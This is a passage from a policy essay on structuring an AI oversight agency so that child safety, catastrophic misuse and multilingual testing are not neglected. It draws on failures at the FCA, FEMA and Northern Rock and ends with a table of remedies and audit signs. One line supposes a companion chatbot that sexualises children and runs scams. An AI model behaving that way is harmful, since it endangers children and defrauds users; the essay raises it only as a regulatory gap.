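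Specialisation did not prevent neglect in the new bodies either. London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that the FCA supervised, collapsed in 2019 after about 11,600 people put £237 million into its bonds. An independent investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster found that the FCA had failed to supervise the firm effectively. Staff had not followed up many warnings because the FCA's rules did not cover the bonds. The FCA was responsible only for conduct, yet it overlooked serious misconduct at the edge of its remit. A companion chatbot that sexualises children and also runs scams could fall into a similar gap between two AI bodies.

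### Remedies and signs of neglect

Ring-fenced budgets give each task a minimum that managers can't move. In the invented agency, a floor of 40 staff for each task would leave 60 people on everyday cases and 40 on rare threats when rare threats earn half credit. The value of the work would be 99.5 percent of the best result, so the floor doesn't have to be exactly right. But an agency can keep the money in the correct column while posts stay empty or staff work on something else. A table of planned spending would not have shown FEMA's vacancies. A fixed floor also becomes outdated as the risks change, so Parliament or the board should review it every year or two.

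If each task has its own head, one person loses standing when that task goes badly. Britain's two financial regulators have separate heads but still coordinate. Each chief executive sits on the other's board, and the banking regulator can stop the Financial Conduct Authority from acting in ways that might destabilise the financial system. An AI agency could similarly let the head of weapons testing keep a dangerous detail out of a child-safety publication, but the law should limit that power to information that is actually secret. Otherwise officials could easily cite "security" to block an embarrassing report. Having separate heads also costs more, and each can assume that an awkward case belongs to the other.

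Shared laboratories work well for resources that both tasks need, such as test software, computing power and translation. They save the most money when specialists are scarce. But an urgent request about a new cyber ability will usually look more important than a routine test of how a chatbot answers teenagers in Kiswahili, and if urgent requests always go first, the routine test may never happen. The laboratory should reserve time for each task and publish how long each one waits. Secure rooms for dangerous biology and legally authorised facilities for CSAM must stay separate, whatever else the teams share.

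Joint reporting requires the agency to describe both tasks in one document, so legislators can see what it has left out. The report needs different measures for each task. Child-safety staff can report cases, response times and how many victims they helped. A count of attacks that didn't happen would be meaningless, so staff who work on rare threats can instead report exercises completed, models tested before release and weaknesses that developers have since repaired, with the details kept secret. Holmström and Milgrom's result is also a reason not to tie budgets to any of these numbers, because managers would then favour whichever are easiest to raise.

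| Remedy | How it can fail | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budgets | Posts stay empty, or staff work on the other task | Vacancies lasting over six months; time sheets that differ from the budget |
| Separate heads | Each leaves difficult cases to the other | Cases that both heads passed on; months without a joint meeting |
| Shared laboratories | Urgent requests always push the same work back | Waiting times by type of harm; tests postponed more than twice |
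| Joint reporting | Easy counts take the place of judgement | Targets for one task only; the same paragraph about the other every year |

An auditor should check what people did before reading what the agency says about its priorities. The Northern Rock records showed a long gap between assessments and no corrections in progress, which would have raised questions well before the bank failed. The unfinished follow-up to Hurricane Pam was a similar warning sign. An auditor of an AI agency could ask for the date of the last full test of each harm in each major language, the faults found and the name of the person who had to repair them, and would learn more from blank entries than from a low number of incidents.

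Multilingual reliability needs particular care in any of these arrangements because it is the easiest of the three subjects to treat as a support service for other teams. Suppose the agency of 100 assigns 40 staff to child safety, 40 to catastrophic misuse and 20 to a common pool of engineers and translators. The translators will spend their time on whatever the two larger teams request. Nobody will check whether a model gives the right dose of a medicine in Telugu unless someone in the pool has the authority and a few reserved weeks of laboratory time to do it.
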